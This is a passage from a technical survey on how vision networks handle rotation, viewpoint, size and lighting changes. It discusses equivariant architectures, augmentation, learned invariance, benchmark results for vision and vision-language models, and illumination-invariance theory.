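Canonicalisation improved robustness far more than augmentation did, but it lowered the score on upright images by 6 points. The last column differs from the first because the invariance is not exact. Rotating a grid of pixels requires estimating values between them, and small errors in these estimates can change the answer. On HAM10000, a set of skin images with no natural upright position, canonicalisation lowered the score on unrotated images by only about half a point.

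Other systems use a trained network to estimate the pose. Its estimate has to change consistently with the image, so if the image turns by a further 20 degrees, the estimate should increase by 20 degrees. Tai, Bailis and Valiant (2019), in *Equivariant Transformer Networks*, found that a convolutional network trained on 50,000 rotated digits was consistent only over a limited range of angles. A rotation-equivariant network trained on 10,000 digits came close to full consistency.

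One way to handle rotation is to redraw the image in polar coordinates, with angle along one axis and distance from the centre along the other. A rotation about the centre then becomes a shift, which convolution already handles. A logarithmic horizontal axis likewise turns horizontal stretching into a shift, because multiplying a length adds a constant to its logarithm.

Adding canonicalisation to a network that already recognises upright photographs well can reduce its accuracy on them by more than it improves accuracy on rotated ones. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (Rahman, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three networks trained on large image collections. On upright ImageNet photographs, adding canonicalisation lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for a vision transformer, 1.1 for DINOv2 and 5.8 for ResNet-50. On photographs rotated by up to 60 degrees, the transformer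 gained 3.3 points and DINOv2 gained 2.1, but ResNet-50 gained almost nothing. The invariance was also inexact, because rotation removes corner pixels, which can change the estimated pose.

### Equivariant vision transformers

*Alias-Free ViT* describes vision transformers as even more sensitive to shifts than convolutional networks and proposes a design that is robust to shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

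*A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) adapts each part of the transformer to rotations and reflections. The grid of patches has to map onto itself, so square patches suit 90-degree rotations and hexagonal patches suit 60-degree rotations. A transformer also adds a code to each patch to mark its position, and the code for the top left corner must become the code for whichever corner the patch moves to.

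Attention, the step in which patches exchange information, compares a vector (a list of numbers) from one patch, called the query, with a vector from another, called the key, by taking their dot product. In the equivariant version, rotating the image rotates both vectors together. The dot product depends only on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, so it stays the same, and each patch still draws on the same other patches.

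Ông and Bökman proved that this restriction excludes no equivariant function when attention uses a single set of comparisons, called a head. Real transformers use several heads, and the restriction can then exclude some equivariant functions. With two heads and a mirror reflection, for example, each head could be symmetric in itself, or the reflection could exchange the two heads. A designer has to choose one arrangement in advance, which rules out functions that only the other could produce.

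Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs When Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-Head Self-Attention*, prove that this happens in general. An ordinary attention layer can represent equivariant functions of a very large number of different types, while each exactly equivariant design of the same size covers at most one. Multiplying the number of heads by the size of the group removes the restriction. Ông and Bökman also see the result as an argument for equivariant attention, because every permitted arrangement is easy to build and researchers have so far tried only two extreme ones.

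### How much built-in rotation helps

These constructions guarantee how a network responds to rotation, but not that it will be more accurate. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) tested the effect of quarter-turn equivariance on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The equivariant version, ConvNeXt-C4, also produces 768 features, but arranges them in four groups of 192, one for each orientation. Sharing weights across orientations reduces the number of parameters from 50.3 million to 8.4 million.

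They trained models on nine datasets with between 3,300 and 262,000 training images, using three random starts for each. The equivariant readout passes all four groups to the final classifier. The invariant readout first converts them into quantities that do not change when the image rotates. They also trained an ordinary ConvNeXt on images rotated by random quarter-turns. The table lists the datasets from smallest to largest, with accuracy in percent. The models in the last two columns were pretrained on ImageNet.

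| Dataset | ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt with rotated copies | C4, invariant readout | C4, equivariant readout | ConvNeXt, pre-trained | C4 equivariant, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 56.1 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 95.7 | 94.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 29.1 | 16.0 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 86.3 | 82.2 |
| Office-Home | 54.7 | 39.9 | 58.4 | 65.8 | 87.8 | 86.5 |
| Caltech-256 | 54.8 | 42.7 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
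| SUN397 | 35.8 | 25.1 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 67.0 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1 | 60.8 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| MINC-2500 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| Food-101 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 85.2 | 84.1 |
| PCam | 83.2 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 |

When trained from scratch, the equivariant model beat ConvNeXt on all nine datasets, by 10.26 points on average. Its equivariant readout was 4.97 points better than the invariant one. Training ConvNeXt on rotated copies reduced its accuracy by 7.71 points.

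Hölzl and colleagues mention rotating images only when training the augmented models, so the test images were apparently in their usual orientation. The accuracies therefore measure how efficiently a model learns from limited data, not how well it handles rotated images. The augmented model was also at a disadvantage, because it had to learn four orientations but was tested on only one.

The models rank differently on robustness, which was measured separately. Quarter-turns left 90% of the augmented model's predictions unchanged, compared with 66% for the ordinary ConvNeXt and 69% for the equivariant model. The equivariant model scores so low because its final classifier can weight the four orientations differently, so its predictions can change even though its features turn predictably.

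The advantage of equivariance shrank as the datasets grew. With N training images, the fitted line is

gain = 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀ N

The line gives about 14 points at 10,000 images and reaches zero near 267,000. This break-even estimate is uncertain because the line is fitted to nine datasets and crosses zero just beyond the size of the largest. Leaving out the aircraft dataset reduces the slope from 9.72 to 6.23 points for each tenfold increase in data.

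After pre-training on ImageNet, the equivariant model was 2.84 points worse than ConvNeXt on average. For someone who can start from a pre-trained network, these results give no reason to prefer the equivariant model for classifying upright photographs.

The largest gain from equivariance, 27.87 points, came on aircraft photographs, which have a strong sense of up and down. PCam, a set of tissue images with no preferred orientation, gained less than 2 points. Hölzl and colleagues conclude that equivariance makes up for scarce data and that symmetry in the dataset does not predict the gain. The comparison between these two datasets is weak evidence about symmetry, however, because PCam is also the largest of the nine datasets.

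They also tested whether the classifier uses the orientation information. The classifier multiplies each of the four groups of features, z₀ to z₃, by its own weights, W₀ to W₃, and adds the results. They replaced all four sets of weights with their average, so the classifier could use only the sum of the four groups. Accuracy fell by 9.19 points in models trained from scratch and by 4.90 points after pre-training. Orientation was therefore useful even for naming objects. They did not retrain the edited classifiers, which may be why the 9.19-point drop is larger than the 4.97-point gap between the two readouts.

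Results were similar for transformers. When trained from scratch, a rotation-equivariant transformer beat a conventional one by an average of 10.54 points, although the two also differed in other ways.

### Expressive power and soft equivariance

Some drawbacks of exact symmetry are mathematical. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks, where each unit in the first layer bends the network's output along a line or plane. If the output must be symmetric, every bend needs its mirror-image or rotated copies, which require more units.

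A simple case is the function |x|, which has the same value for x and −x. One ReLU unit can produce max(0, x), which equals |x| for positive x. If the network must also give the same output for x and −x, a single unit can only output zero everywhere. With two units, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x| exactly.

Chen and colleagues prove that, if the target is invariant and the data are symmetric, multiplying the number of units by the size of the group is always enough to compensate. The larger network still has fewer degrees of freedom than the original, so it may need less data. This fits the results for ConvNeXt-C4, which did best when data were scarce.

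Another drawback arises when the symmetry holds only partly for the task. King and colleagues consider predicting whether a tropical cyclone will strengthen rapidly. A small rotation of the image should make little difference, but a storm's motion makes it lopsided, so its orientation is informative. Their networks take the maximum over a limited range of transformations instead of the whole group, which makes them stable under small rotations but sensitive to large ones.

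Rahman and colleagues make the degree of symmetry adjustable. For a given type of transformation, they calculate how much a very small transformation changes each of a set of basic pixel patterns. A layer's weights may then combine only the patterns whose change is below a cut-off b. The lower the cut-off, the closer the layer must be to invariant. For shifts, the permitted patterns are the smooth ones, so the method reduces to Zhang's blurring.

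For rotations in the plane, the error of such a layer, relative to its sensitivity and the size of its input, is at most πb plus a remainder from the approximation. A similar bound holds for equivariant layers, but augmentation doesn't provide one.

The method can modify networks that have already been trained. On ImageNet, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 81.67% to 82.28% on upright photographs, and from 77.29% to 80.56% on photographs turned by up to 30 degrees. DINOv2 improved by 1.0 point on the upright photographs and 1.6 points on the turned ones, and ResNet-50 improved by less than half a point on both. These networks had already learned from large collections of photographs, the situation in which the exactly equivariant ConvNeXt fell behind.

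### Why the guarantees stop at the image plane

All these proofs require a rule that gives the transformed image from the original. No such rule exists for a solid object turning in space. *Defining an action of SO(d)-rotations on images generated by projections* (2022) shows that the problem arises even when the object is known, because two poses can produce the same image and the same further rotation can then produce two different images.

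For example, a wire ring seen from far away forms the same ellipse whether it is tilted 30 degrees forwards or 30 degrees backwards. If the ring is then tilted a further 30 degrees forwards, the ellipse becomes narrower in the first case and becomes a circle in the second, so T would have to turn the same image into two different ones.

A designer who assumes an object's shape can derive a rule for how its pixels move when it rotates. *Warped Convolutions* (2016) does this for a sphere of known radius at a known distance from the camera. Each pixel then corresponds to a known point on the sphere, so a formula gives its new position after a rotation. Applied to a car, the formula would move the pixels as if they lay on a sphere.

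Other methods learn the missing step. *Image to Icosahedral Projection for SO(3) Object Reasoning from Single-View Images* (Klee, Biza and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to project the image onto an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and then applies group convolutions to the result. The convolutions are equivariant to the icosahedron's rotations, but the learned projection is not, so the complete model is only approximately equivariant. Howell and colleagues require exact equivariance only for rotations in the image plane, and build three-dimensional features consistent with those rotations.

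An input can be rotated exactly in three dimensions if it is three-dimensional, such as a cloud of measured points. Gandikota and colleagues obtain provable invariance for such clouds. But if a scanner has measured a car only from the front, rotating the cloud does not add the missing points on the car's sides.

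## Invariance learned from varied training images

A network trained on photographs of many cars from many directions can learn what the unseen side of a car usually looks like, although no formula turns a front view into a side view. What the network learns depends on which changes the training images contain and which objects undergo them.

### Losses that reward invariance

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. With augmentation, the network sees an image x with label y in many transformed versions Tx, and training minimises

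L = average over x and T of ℓ(f(Tx), y)

where ℓ is the loss on a single image. The loss is smallest when the network outputs "car" for both the original photograph and a darkened copy. This rewards an invariant output, but only for the transformations used in training. The features inside the network don't have to be invariant. The network could use one set of features for bright cars and another for dark ones, and still label both correctly.

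Self-supervised training needs no labels and acts on the features directly. It makes two altered copies of an image, T₁x and T₂x, passes both through the same encoder f, and penalises the distance between the results:

L = ‖f(T₁x) − f(T₂x)‖²

An encoder could reduce this loss to zero by giving every image the same features, so the method needs a further ingredient. Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR, also push apart the features of different images. If z₁ and z₂ are the features of the two copies, the loss for the pair is

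L = −log [ exp(s(z₁, z₂)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(z₁, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum runs over z₂ and the features of the other images in the batch, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose τ is 0.5, two copies of the car photograph have a similarity of 0.9, and two other images have similarities of 0.1 and 0.2 to the first copy. The fraction in the brackets is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the encoder gave every image the same features, all three similarities would be 1, the fraction would be a third, and the loss would rise to 1.10. The encoder minimizes the loss by keeping what the copies share and what distinguishes them from other images. Keeping whatever differs between the copies, which may include the car's size, does not help reduce the loss.

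The standard augmentation for photographs, the random resized crop, cuts out a rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the image and resizes it to a fixed size. The smallest crop enlarges the car's area 12.5 times and its width about 3.5 times, roughly as if the camera had moved from 35 metres away to 10.

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, separated the effects of size and position by training ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet with different crops:

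| Augmentation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5 |
| Crop of random size, always central | 67.8 |
| Crop of fixed size, random position | 67.9 |
| Shift of up to 30% | 69.1 |
| Crop of random size and position | 70.1 |

Shifts alone provided most of the gain, even though convolution already treats all positions alike. Zhang showed that subsampling breaks the exact symmetry, which may be part of the reason.

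Accuracy also depended on how often each crop size was used. When the crops covered the same range of sizes but most were very small, accuracy fell to 63.7%, almost the same as with no augmentation. About 12% of classes did worse with the standard crop than without it, in one case by 22 points.

### Measuring invariance inside a network

Accuracy doesn't reveal whether the features themselves are invariant. Bouchacourt and colleagues therefore compared the features of an image with those of its transformed copy:

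I = (b − d(f(x), f(Tx))) / b

In this formula, f gives the features just before the final classification step, and d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). The baseline b is the distance between the features of one image and those of a transformed copy of a different, randomly chosen image. If an image of a car and its rotated copy are 0.1 apart and unrelated images are 0.5 apart, I is 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect invariance, and 0 means the rotated copy is no closer to the original than an unrelated image is. Without the baseline, an encoder that gave all images similar features would appear invariant.

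Stability also has to be judged together with accuracy. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, tested vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. One small model, Phi-3-Vision, scored a perfect 100 for robustness to changes in an object's orientation, but it correctly named only 1.8% of the objects, which came from 90 categories.

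### Architecture, augmentation or data

Bouchacourt and colleagues measured invariance in ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, before and after training and with and without augmentation, to find out where it comes from. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance such as brightness. Training did not change average invariance to enlargement, and it reduced invariance to rotation and shear. Augmentation added a little invariance to shifts but hardly any to enlargement, even though the standard crop enlarges images.

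The architecture made less difference than one might expect. The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the convolutional network, even before training. The untrained ResNet-18 was equivariant but not invariant to shifts.

Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that invariance comes mainly from the variation already present in the training photographs. ImageNet contains photographs of cars in bright and dim light but rarely upside down, so a network trained on it gains little from learning to ignore rotation.

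They tested this explanation by taking pairs of images from the same class, transforming one, and checking whether its features moved closer to those of the other. A transformation that brings the features closer probably describes a way the class naturally varies. No single transformation helped across all classes. For 78% of classes, the best transformation changed appearance rather than geometry. Rotation was best for velvet and wool, which have no natural upright position. The network was also more likely to have become more invariant during training to the transformations that ranked highly.

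The search included only transformations that software can apply to a flat picture. It could not show how much the photographs vary in three-dimensional viewpoint, or whether that variation makes networks invariant to viewpoint.

### Transfer from one class to another

If a network has seen many objects from all sides, it might recognise a new object from an unfamiliar side. In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) tested for this kind of transfer by transforming only some of the categories in the training set. For example, a network might see ten people's faces both upright and rotated, and everyone else's only upright. It is then tested on rotated images of the other faces. If its features are invariant, it should recognise them, because a rotated face would produce nearly the same features as an upright one.

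In one study, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was trained to classify faces by person, and ResNet-18 was trained on ImageNet. As more categories appeared transformed in training, the networks became better at recognising transformed images from the remaining categories. The improvement was large for changes of colour, considerable for blur, and only a few percentage points for rotations of 90 or 180 degrees.

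When very few categories appeared transformed in training, the networks recognised transformed images of those categories almost perfectly, because the transformation itself had become a clue. For example, if only one person's face is ever rotated in training, a network can learn to label any rotated face as that person. The networks did tend to mistake other people's transformed faces for those of the few people whose faces had been transformed in training.

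Jang and colleagues also measured invariance in a network's individual neurons. They compared each neuron's response to an image before and after the transformation, divided the difference between the two responses by their sum, and subtracted the result from 1. For example, responses of 0.8 and 0.4 give a score of 0.67. They included only images to which the neuron responded, because a neuron that responded to neither version would otherwise count as perfectly invariant. Switching off all the inactive neurons, 80 to 90% of the total for a typical image, reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

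This measure correlated with accuracy on categories that had appeared only untransformed, but it did not predict accuracy on those that had appeared transformed. A network can therefore do well on rotated copies of familiar categories without having invariant features. In networks that did this, some neurons responded mainly to upright images and others mainly to rotated ones.

The evidence on rotation comes only from faces. Jang and colleagues tested blur, filtering and noise on ImageNet, but not rotation, because ImageNet's photographs already show objects at different orientations and sizes.

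Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, found poor transfer for other geometric changes. They placed 3D models of 54 classes of object against photographic backgrounds and varied one factor at a time, such as pose, size or position. When only half of the classes varied during training, changing a factor in the other half lowered accuracy by 50 points on average, compared with about 20 points when no classes had varied. For position alone, the drop grew from 6 points to 46. The networks had probably learned to use an unusual position as a clue to the class, as in the experiment with faces. Only classes very similar to the varied ones were less affected.

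### A theory of when transfer works

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) explain mathematically why transfer is difficult. They first trained networks on handwritten digits at eight angles, leaving out the upright images of one digit, such as 5. A convolutional network, a vision transformer and a simpler network all did much worse on the missing upright images than on other new images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but adding more intermediate angles did.

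Their theory uses the fact that an extremely wide network behaves like kernel regression, a method that predicts a label from the labels of similar training examples. The network's architecture determines the kernel, which is the function that measures similarity.

Take a 4 and a 7, each upright and upside down, and give the 4s the label +1 and the 7s the label −1. The upright 4 is missing from training. When each set of images is evenly spaced around its orbit and the two sets interleave, the error on the missing image is

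error = (1/λ_N) / average of all 1/λ

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all the images. Each corresponds to a pattern of labels around the ring of images and is large if similar images have similar labels in that pattern. λ_N corresponds to the pattern that alternates between +1 and −1, which is the correct labelling because the two digits alternate around the ring.

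Suppose every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, and each 4 has a similarity of 0.2 to each 7. The result then depends on how similar a digit is to its own upside-down version:

| Similarity of a digit to its upside-down version | Eigenvalues (λ_N last) | Error | Prediction for the missing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0, 0.4, 0.4, 1.2 | 0.53 | +0.47, correct |
| 0.1 | 1.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 1.32 | −0.32, wrong |

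In the second row, the network was trained on the 7 both ways up but still has not learned that turning a digit upside down preserves its identity. It classifies the missing 4 as a 7 because the two 7s together outweigh the one weakly similar 4.

Perin and Deny conclude that transfer works when the classes are far apart and the views of each object are close together. Adding intermediate angles helps because the missing view then has closer neighbours of the right class. An architecture with the right symmetry does not need these extra views. For example, a convolutional network that averages its features over all positions has zero error for a missing shift.

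The theory assumes that similarities stay fixed during training, whereas real networks change theirs. Real digits do not interleave evenly, so Perin and Deny also had to average the table of similarities. Even so, the formula's predictions broadly matched the behaviour of ordinary trained networks on rotated digits. The theory also fits the difference Jang and colleagues found between blur and rotation, since a slightly blurred face stays close to the original pixel by pixel, unlike one turned by 180 degrees.

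### Recognition in unusual poses

In 2022, Ibrahim and colleagues found that changes of pose were the hardest test for the pre-trained networks they examined. After further training on objects in their usual settings, the networks recognised 83% of new objects in those settings. Changing the pose lowered accuracy by an average of 50 percentage points, compared with 20 for size and 6 for position.

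Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, compared networks with people. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds, both upright and rotated in three dimensions, and asked viewers to choose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%.

| Viewer | Upright (%) | Unusual pose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
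| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Almost half of the unusual poses were included because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, which made the test harder for networks. On the poses EfficientNet had got right, the five networks averaged 80%, while people were still nearly perfect.

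When people saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, they were about as inaccurate as the networks but made different mistakes. All the networks classified a stretcher as a matchstick, possibly because its legs resemble matches, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. Ollikka and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on rotated images performed well when the picture was rotated but still failed when the object turned in depth.

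Accuracy depends on the type of view as well as the angle. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) tested CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, on stable, unfamiliar and accidental viewpoints. In an accidental viewpoint, a chance alignment with the camera hides the object's shape, as when a plate appears edge-on. On a set of real objects, CLIP's accuracy was 79% for stable views, 68% for unfamiliar ones and 48% for accidental ones. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because an accidental view can fit several objects equally well.

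Newer encoders still differ widely in how well they handle changes in viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares encoders on increasingly different views of the same objects. DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder, was generally the best, and SigLIP2, which learns from captions, deteriorated substantially at extreme viewpoints. But at those viewpoints DINOv3 was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands.

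Some encoders contain more information about rotation than their outputs show. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, tested the features of several vision transformers on tasks based on psychologists' tests of mental rotation. Self-supervised transformers captured geometric structure better than those trained on labels, and intermediate layers did better than final ones. Performance fell as rotations became more complex and hid more of the object.

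Vision-language models show a similar gap between features and answers. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 models averaged 87.8% accuracy at detecting whether an object had rotated, and the strongest were almost perfect. The models were much worse at estimating the angle, and their answers clustered on a few standard angles. For coarse angle estimates, a linear readout trained on the models' internal features did substantially better than the models' answers.

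*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests models on images whose meaning can change when they are turned upside down, as when a 6 becomes a 9. The models could read the turned image when shown it, but could not reliably predict it from the original. Recognising both orientations therefore does not show that a model can work out how one turns into the other.

### Recognition at unusual sizes

Current vision-language models may handle small objects badly even when they receive all the objects' pixels. A separate problem is that the service running the model may remove those pixels before the model receives the image.

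Earlier tests found lower accuracy for small objects but did not separate the two. Fan and colleagues tested 21 models and found that reliability declined steadily as objects shrank, until it reached its minimum at a certain size and stayed there. *CIVET* (2025) found that reducing objects to a quarter of their usual size lowered accuracy in most cases.

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured the effect of shrinking directly. They printed five-character codes at different sizes on plain backgrounds and found the capital-letter height at which each model read half the codes correctly. They varied the width of the background from 1,024 to 8,000 pixels without changing the size of the letters in the original file.

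| Model | Readable height, 1,024-pixel image | Readable height, 8,000-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 pixels | 14.4 pixels |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 pixels | 12.0 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 pixels | 13.2 pixels |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.2 pixels | 15.7 pixels |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 pixels | 15.1 pixels |

The figures for GPT-6.1 Sol come from a setting that shrinks large images, because the default setting rejects the largest ones.

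For Claude, shrinking explains most of the increase. One of Claude's settings keeps 1.74 times as many pixels along each side as the other. On the largest image, the letters had to be 1.73 times as tall for Haiku and 1.78 times as tall for Sonnet when the service used the lower setting. Qwen's service left images up to 4,096 pixels wide at full size, but the readable height still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels, so some of Qwen's difficulty must come from the model.

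Enlarging the relevant part of an image before the model receives it recovers much of the loss. On 601 questions about small objects in large photographs, sending the Claude and Gemini models up to nine overlapping tiles with an overview raised their accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. Like canonicalisation, this method changes the input.

In about half the cases where a detail had been lost, each family of models answered that it could not tell. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48% of all cases with lost detail, compared with 5 to 9% for Claude. A system that relies on the model to flag missing detail would therefore work better with Claude.

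### Learning how features move

Another approach is to learn an equivariant rule from a few examples of a transformation and then apply the rule repeatedly. If a matrix φ changes an image's features in the same way that rotating the image by 36 degrees would, applying φ five times should have the effect of a 180-degree rotation, even if the network has never seen an upside-down image.

Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, tested this on handwritten digits against random chequered backgrounds. In training, their network saw digits turned by at most 72 degrees either way, in steps of 36. It received two copies of each digit, turned by k₁ and k₂ steps, and used the inverse of φ to undo both rotations in the features:

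Z₁ = φ^(−k₁) f(T^(k₁)x) and Z₂ = φ^(−k₂) f(T^(k₂)x)

The loss combined the classification error for Z₁ with ‖Z₁ − Z₂‖². Unlike the self-supervised loss, it lets the encoder's features change when the image rotates, provided that φ can reverse the change. Dinh and Deny fixed φ in advance in one version. In another, the network learned φ, with an extra penalty that encouraged repeated applications of φ to eventually return to the starting point.

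At test time, the network usually isn't given the angle a digit has turned, so it applies each possible correction and keeps the one whose result is closest to a stored example in the standard pose. The table compares accuracy at the standard position with accuracy well outside the training range, in which shifts never exceeded 4 pixels.

| Method | No rotation (%) | 180° rotation (%) | No shift (%) | Horizontal shift of 14 pixels (%) |
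|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 77.3 | 25.6 | 89.5 | 28.3 |
| Fixed operator, transformation inferred | 86.8 | 86.6 | 94.1 | 89.6 |
| Learned operator, transformation inferred | 85.4 | 86.7 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Learned operator, transformation given | 96.1 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 83.7 |

Both operators generalized far beyond the training range, but the learned one was less reliable for large shifts. Dinh and Deny report 71.7% accuracy for the learned operator, which contradicts their statement that accuracy under shifts stayed consistently above 90% even far outside that range. For rotations, much of the remaining error came from choosing the wrong correction. With 2,000 stored examples, the network identified the rotation correctly about 72% of the time.

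The method also handled combinations of changes. A network trained only on horizontal or vertical shifts remained accurate for most diagonal ones, although in this test it received the size of the shift. With ten settings for each of four kinds of change, there are 10,000 combinations but only 40 individual settings, so learning each kind separately could save a lot of data.

So far, the evidence comes from images of small digits whose pixels reappear on the opposite side when they move past the edge. Training also requires knowing how many steps separate the copies, which ordinary photographs don't provide. Dinh and Deny say that nobody has yet shown that such methods work outside the training range on large, complex datasets. They add that no theory guarantees that an operator stays accurate beyond that range. It is also unclear, they say, how many layers an encoder would need before an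 operator could represent a turn in depth, though they cite earlier work that imitated such turns.

### Whether more data will be enough

Some evidence supports relying on larger datasets. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people on unusual poses without any published use of an equivariant design. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a similar success on a harder test. The viewer sees two images of one object from different viewpoints and one image of a different object, and has to find the odd one out. Some of the objects are abstract shapes, so recognising a familiar category is not enough. The models were not trained on the task, and earlier vision models had done worse than people on the same benchmark.

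But larger collections of ordinary photographs have helped much less. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four types of network after pre-training on either 1.2 million or 14 million images. With the encoders frozen, the larger collection reduced the average drop in score on unusual poses from 45.9 points to 42.9. In the test by Ollikka and colleagues, a network trained on 3.6 billion images scored 70.1% on unusual poses, only 3 points above the average of the five vision networks.

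Gemini's result does not show whether scale alone is sufficient. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may benefit from different training data or from seeing the two possible names before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also saw the names but did worse than Gemini.

Perin and Deny's theory suggests that the number of images matters less than how closely they cover the possible views. If one car photograph in 100,000 shows a car on its roof, a collection with 100 million car photographs would contain about 1,000 such views. If the collection has only 10,000 photographs of a rare type of crane, and the same proportion show it overturned, there will probably be no overturned example. The network would then have to transfer what it had learned from other vehicles, and in the controlled studies such transfer was weak unless the classes were very similar.

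Collecting or rendering many views of each object would fill these gaps more efficiently than adding ordinary photographs, most of which show objects the right way up. This may be why training on multiple views succeeded when larger collections of single photographs had brought only small gains, although the studies used different models and tests.

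## Coping with changes of lighting

A car's name and distance don't depend on the time of day, so a change in lighting is a nuisance both for naming the car and for deciding when to brake. Its effect on the image can be large. In *On the Effect of Illumination and Face Recognition*, Ho and Kriegman compare four photographs of one person under different lights with photographs of four people under the same light. Any two photographs of the one person differ more, pixel by pixel, than any two of the different people.

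### The Lambertian model

Most of the theory about lighting assumes matte surfaces and uses the Lambertian model:

I = ρL cos θ

I is the brightness of a point in the image. ρ is the albedo, the fraction of incoming light that the surface reflects. L is the strength of the light, and θ is the angle between the direction of the light and the surface normal, a line at right angles to the surface. If θ is more than 90 degrees, the surface faces away from the light and I is zero. Because the surface is matte, the camera's position does not appear in the formula.

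A car door with an albedo of 0.4, under a light of strength 200, has a brightness of 80 when it faces the light and 40 when it is turned 60 degrees away. Under the same light, a paler door with an albedo of 0.8 has a brightness of 80 when turned 60 degrees away. Dark paint in direct light and pale paint in slanting light therefore can't be told apart from a single pixel. The pattern across the whole photograph might be enough to distinguish them.

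### Any two photographs could show the same object

*In Search of Illumination Invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proves that for any two images, even of things as different as a car and a chair, there is a single matte object that produces one image under one distant light and the other under a second.

Ho and Kriegman describe a simple way to construct the object when one light comes from the left and the other from the right, each at 45 degrees to the camera's line of sight. Let I and J be the brightness of a pixel in the two photographs, and let m be the slope of the surface from left to right. The Lambertian model then gives

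I = k(1 + m) and J = k(1 − m)

where k combines the albedo, the strength of the lights and a correction for the slope. Solving for the two unknowns gives m = (I − J)/(I + J) and k = (I + J)/2. The table does this for three neighbouring pixels, with lights of strength 100.

| Pixel | Car photograph (I) | Chair photograph (J) | Slope | Albedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.42 |
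| 3 | 10 | 40 | −0.6 | 0.41 |

Adding up the slopes gives the height of the surface along the row, and repeating this for every row gives the whole object. Since I and J are both positive, the slope lies between −1 and 1. The surface is never as steep as the light rays, so no shadows spoil the result.

Because any two photographs could show the same object, a feature unaffected by lighting must have the same value for all photographs. The viewpoint theorem needed a chain of objects to reach this conclusion, but here one object is enough. Moses and Ullman had already proved a version for objects made of disconnected patches. The result of Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs is stronger because it holds even when the object must have a smooth, connected surface.

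Light that bounces from one part of the object to another changes the calculation, but the theorem still holds for any feature that varies continuously with the image. If the object is almost black, very little light bounces, and brighter lamps can make up for the dark paint.

One way around the theorem is to restrict the objects. Ho and Kriegman point out that some surface could produce both a photograph of Marilyn Monroe and one of Cary Grant, but it is unlikely to look like a face, so a system restricted to faces can reject it. Another way is to use more photographs. Only the slope and the albedo can be chosen at each pixel, and matching two photographs fixes both, so in general no single matte object will fit three arbitrary photographs.

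### The direction of the image gradient

No useful feature is completely unaffected by lighting, but some change much less than others. Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs studied the image gradient, an arrow at each pixel that points in the direction brightness increases fastest. Its length depends heavily on the strength of the light, but its direction is more stable.

On a flat matte surface, such as a poster, a change of light multiplies every pixel by the same number. This changes the length of the gradient arrows but not their direction, so the direction is exactly invariant. On a curved surface with uniform paint, the gradient tends to point in the direction of greatest curvature. A plain coffee mug is the extreme case, because brightness changes only around the mug, not along its height. The arrow can still reverse if the light moves from the left of the mug to the right.

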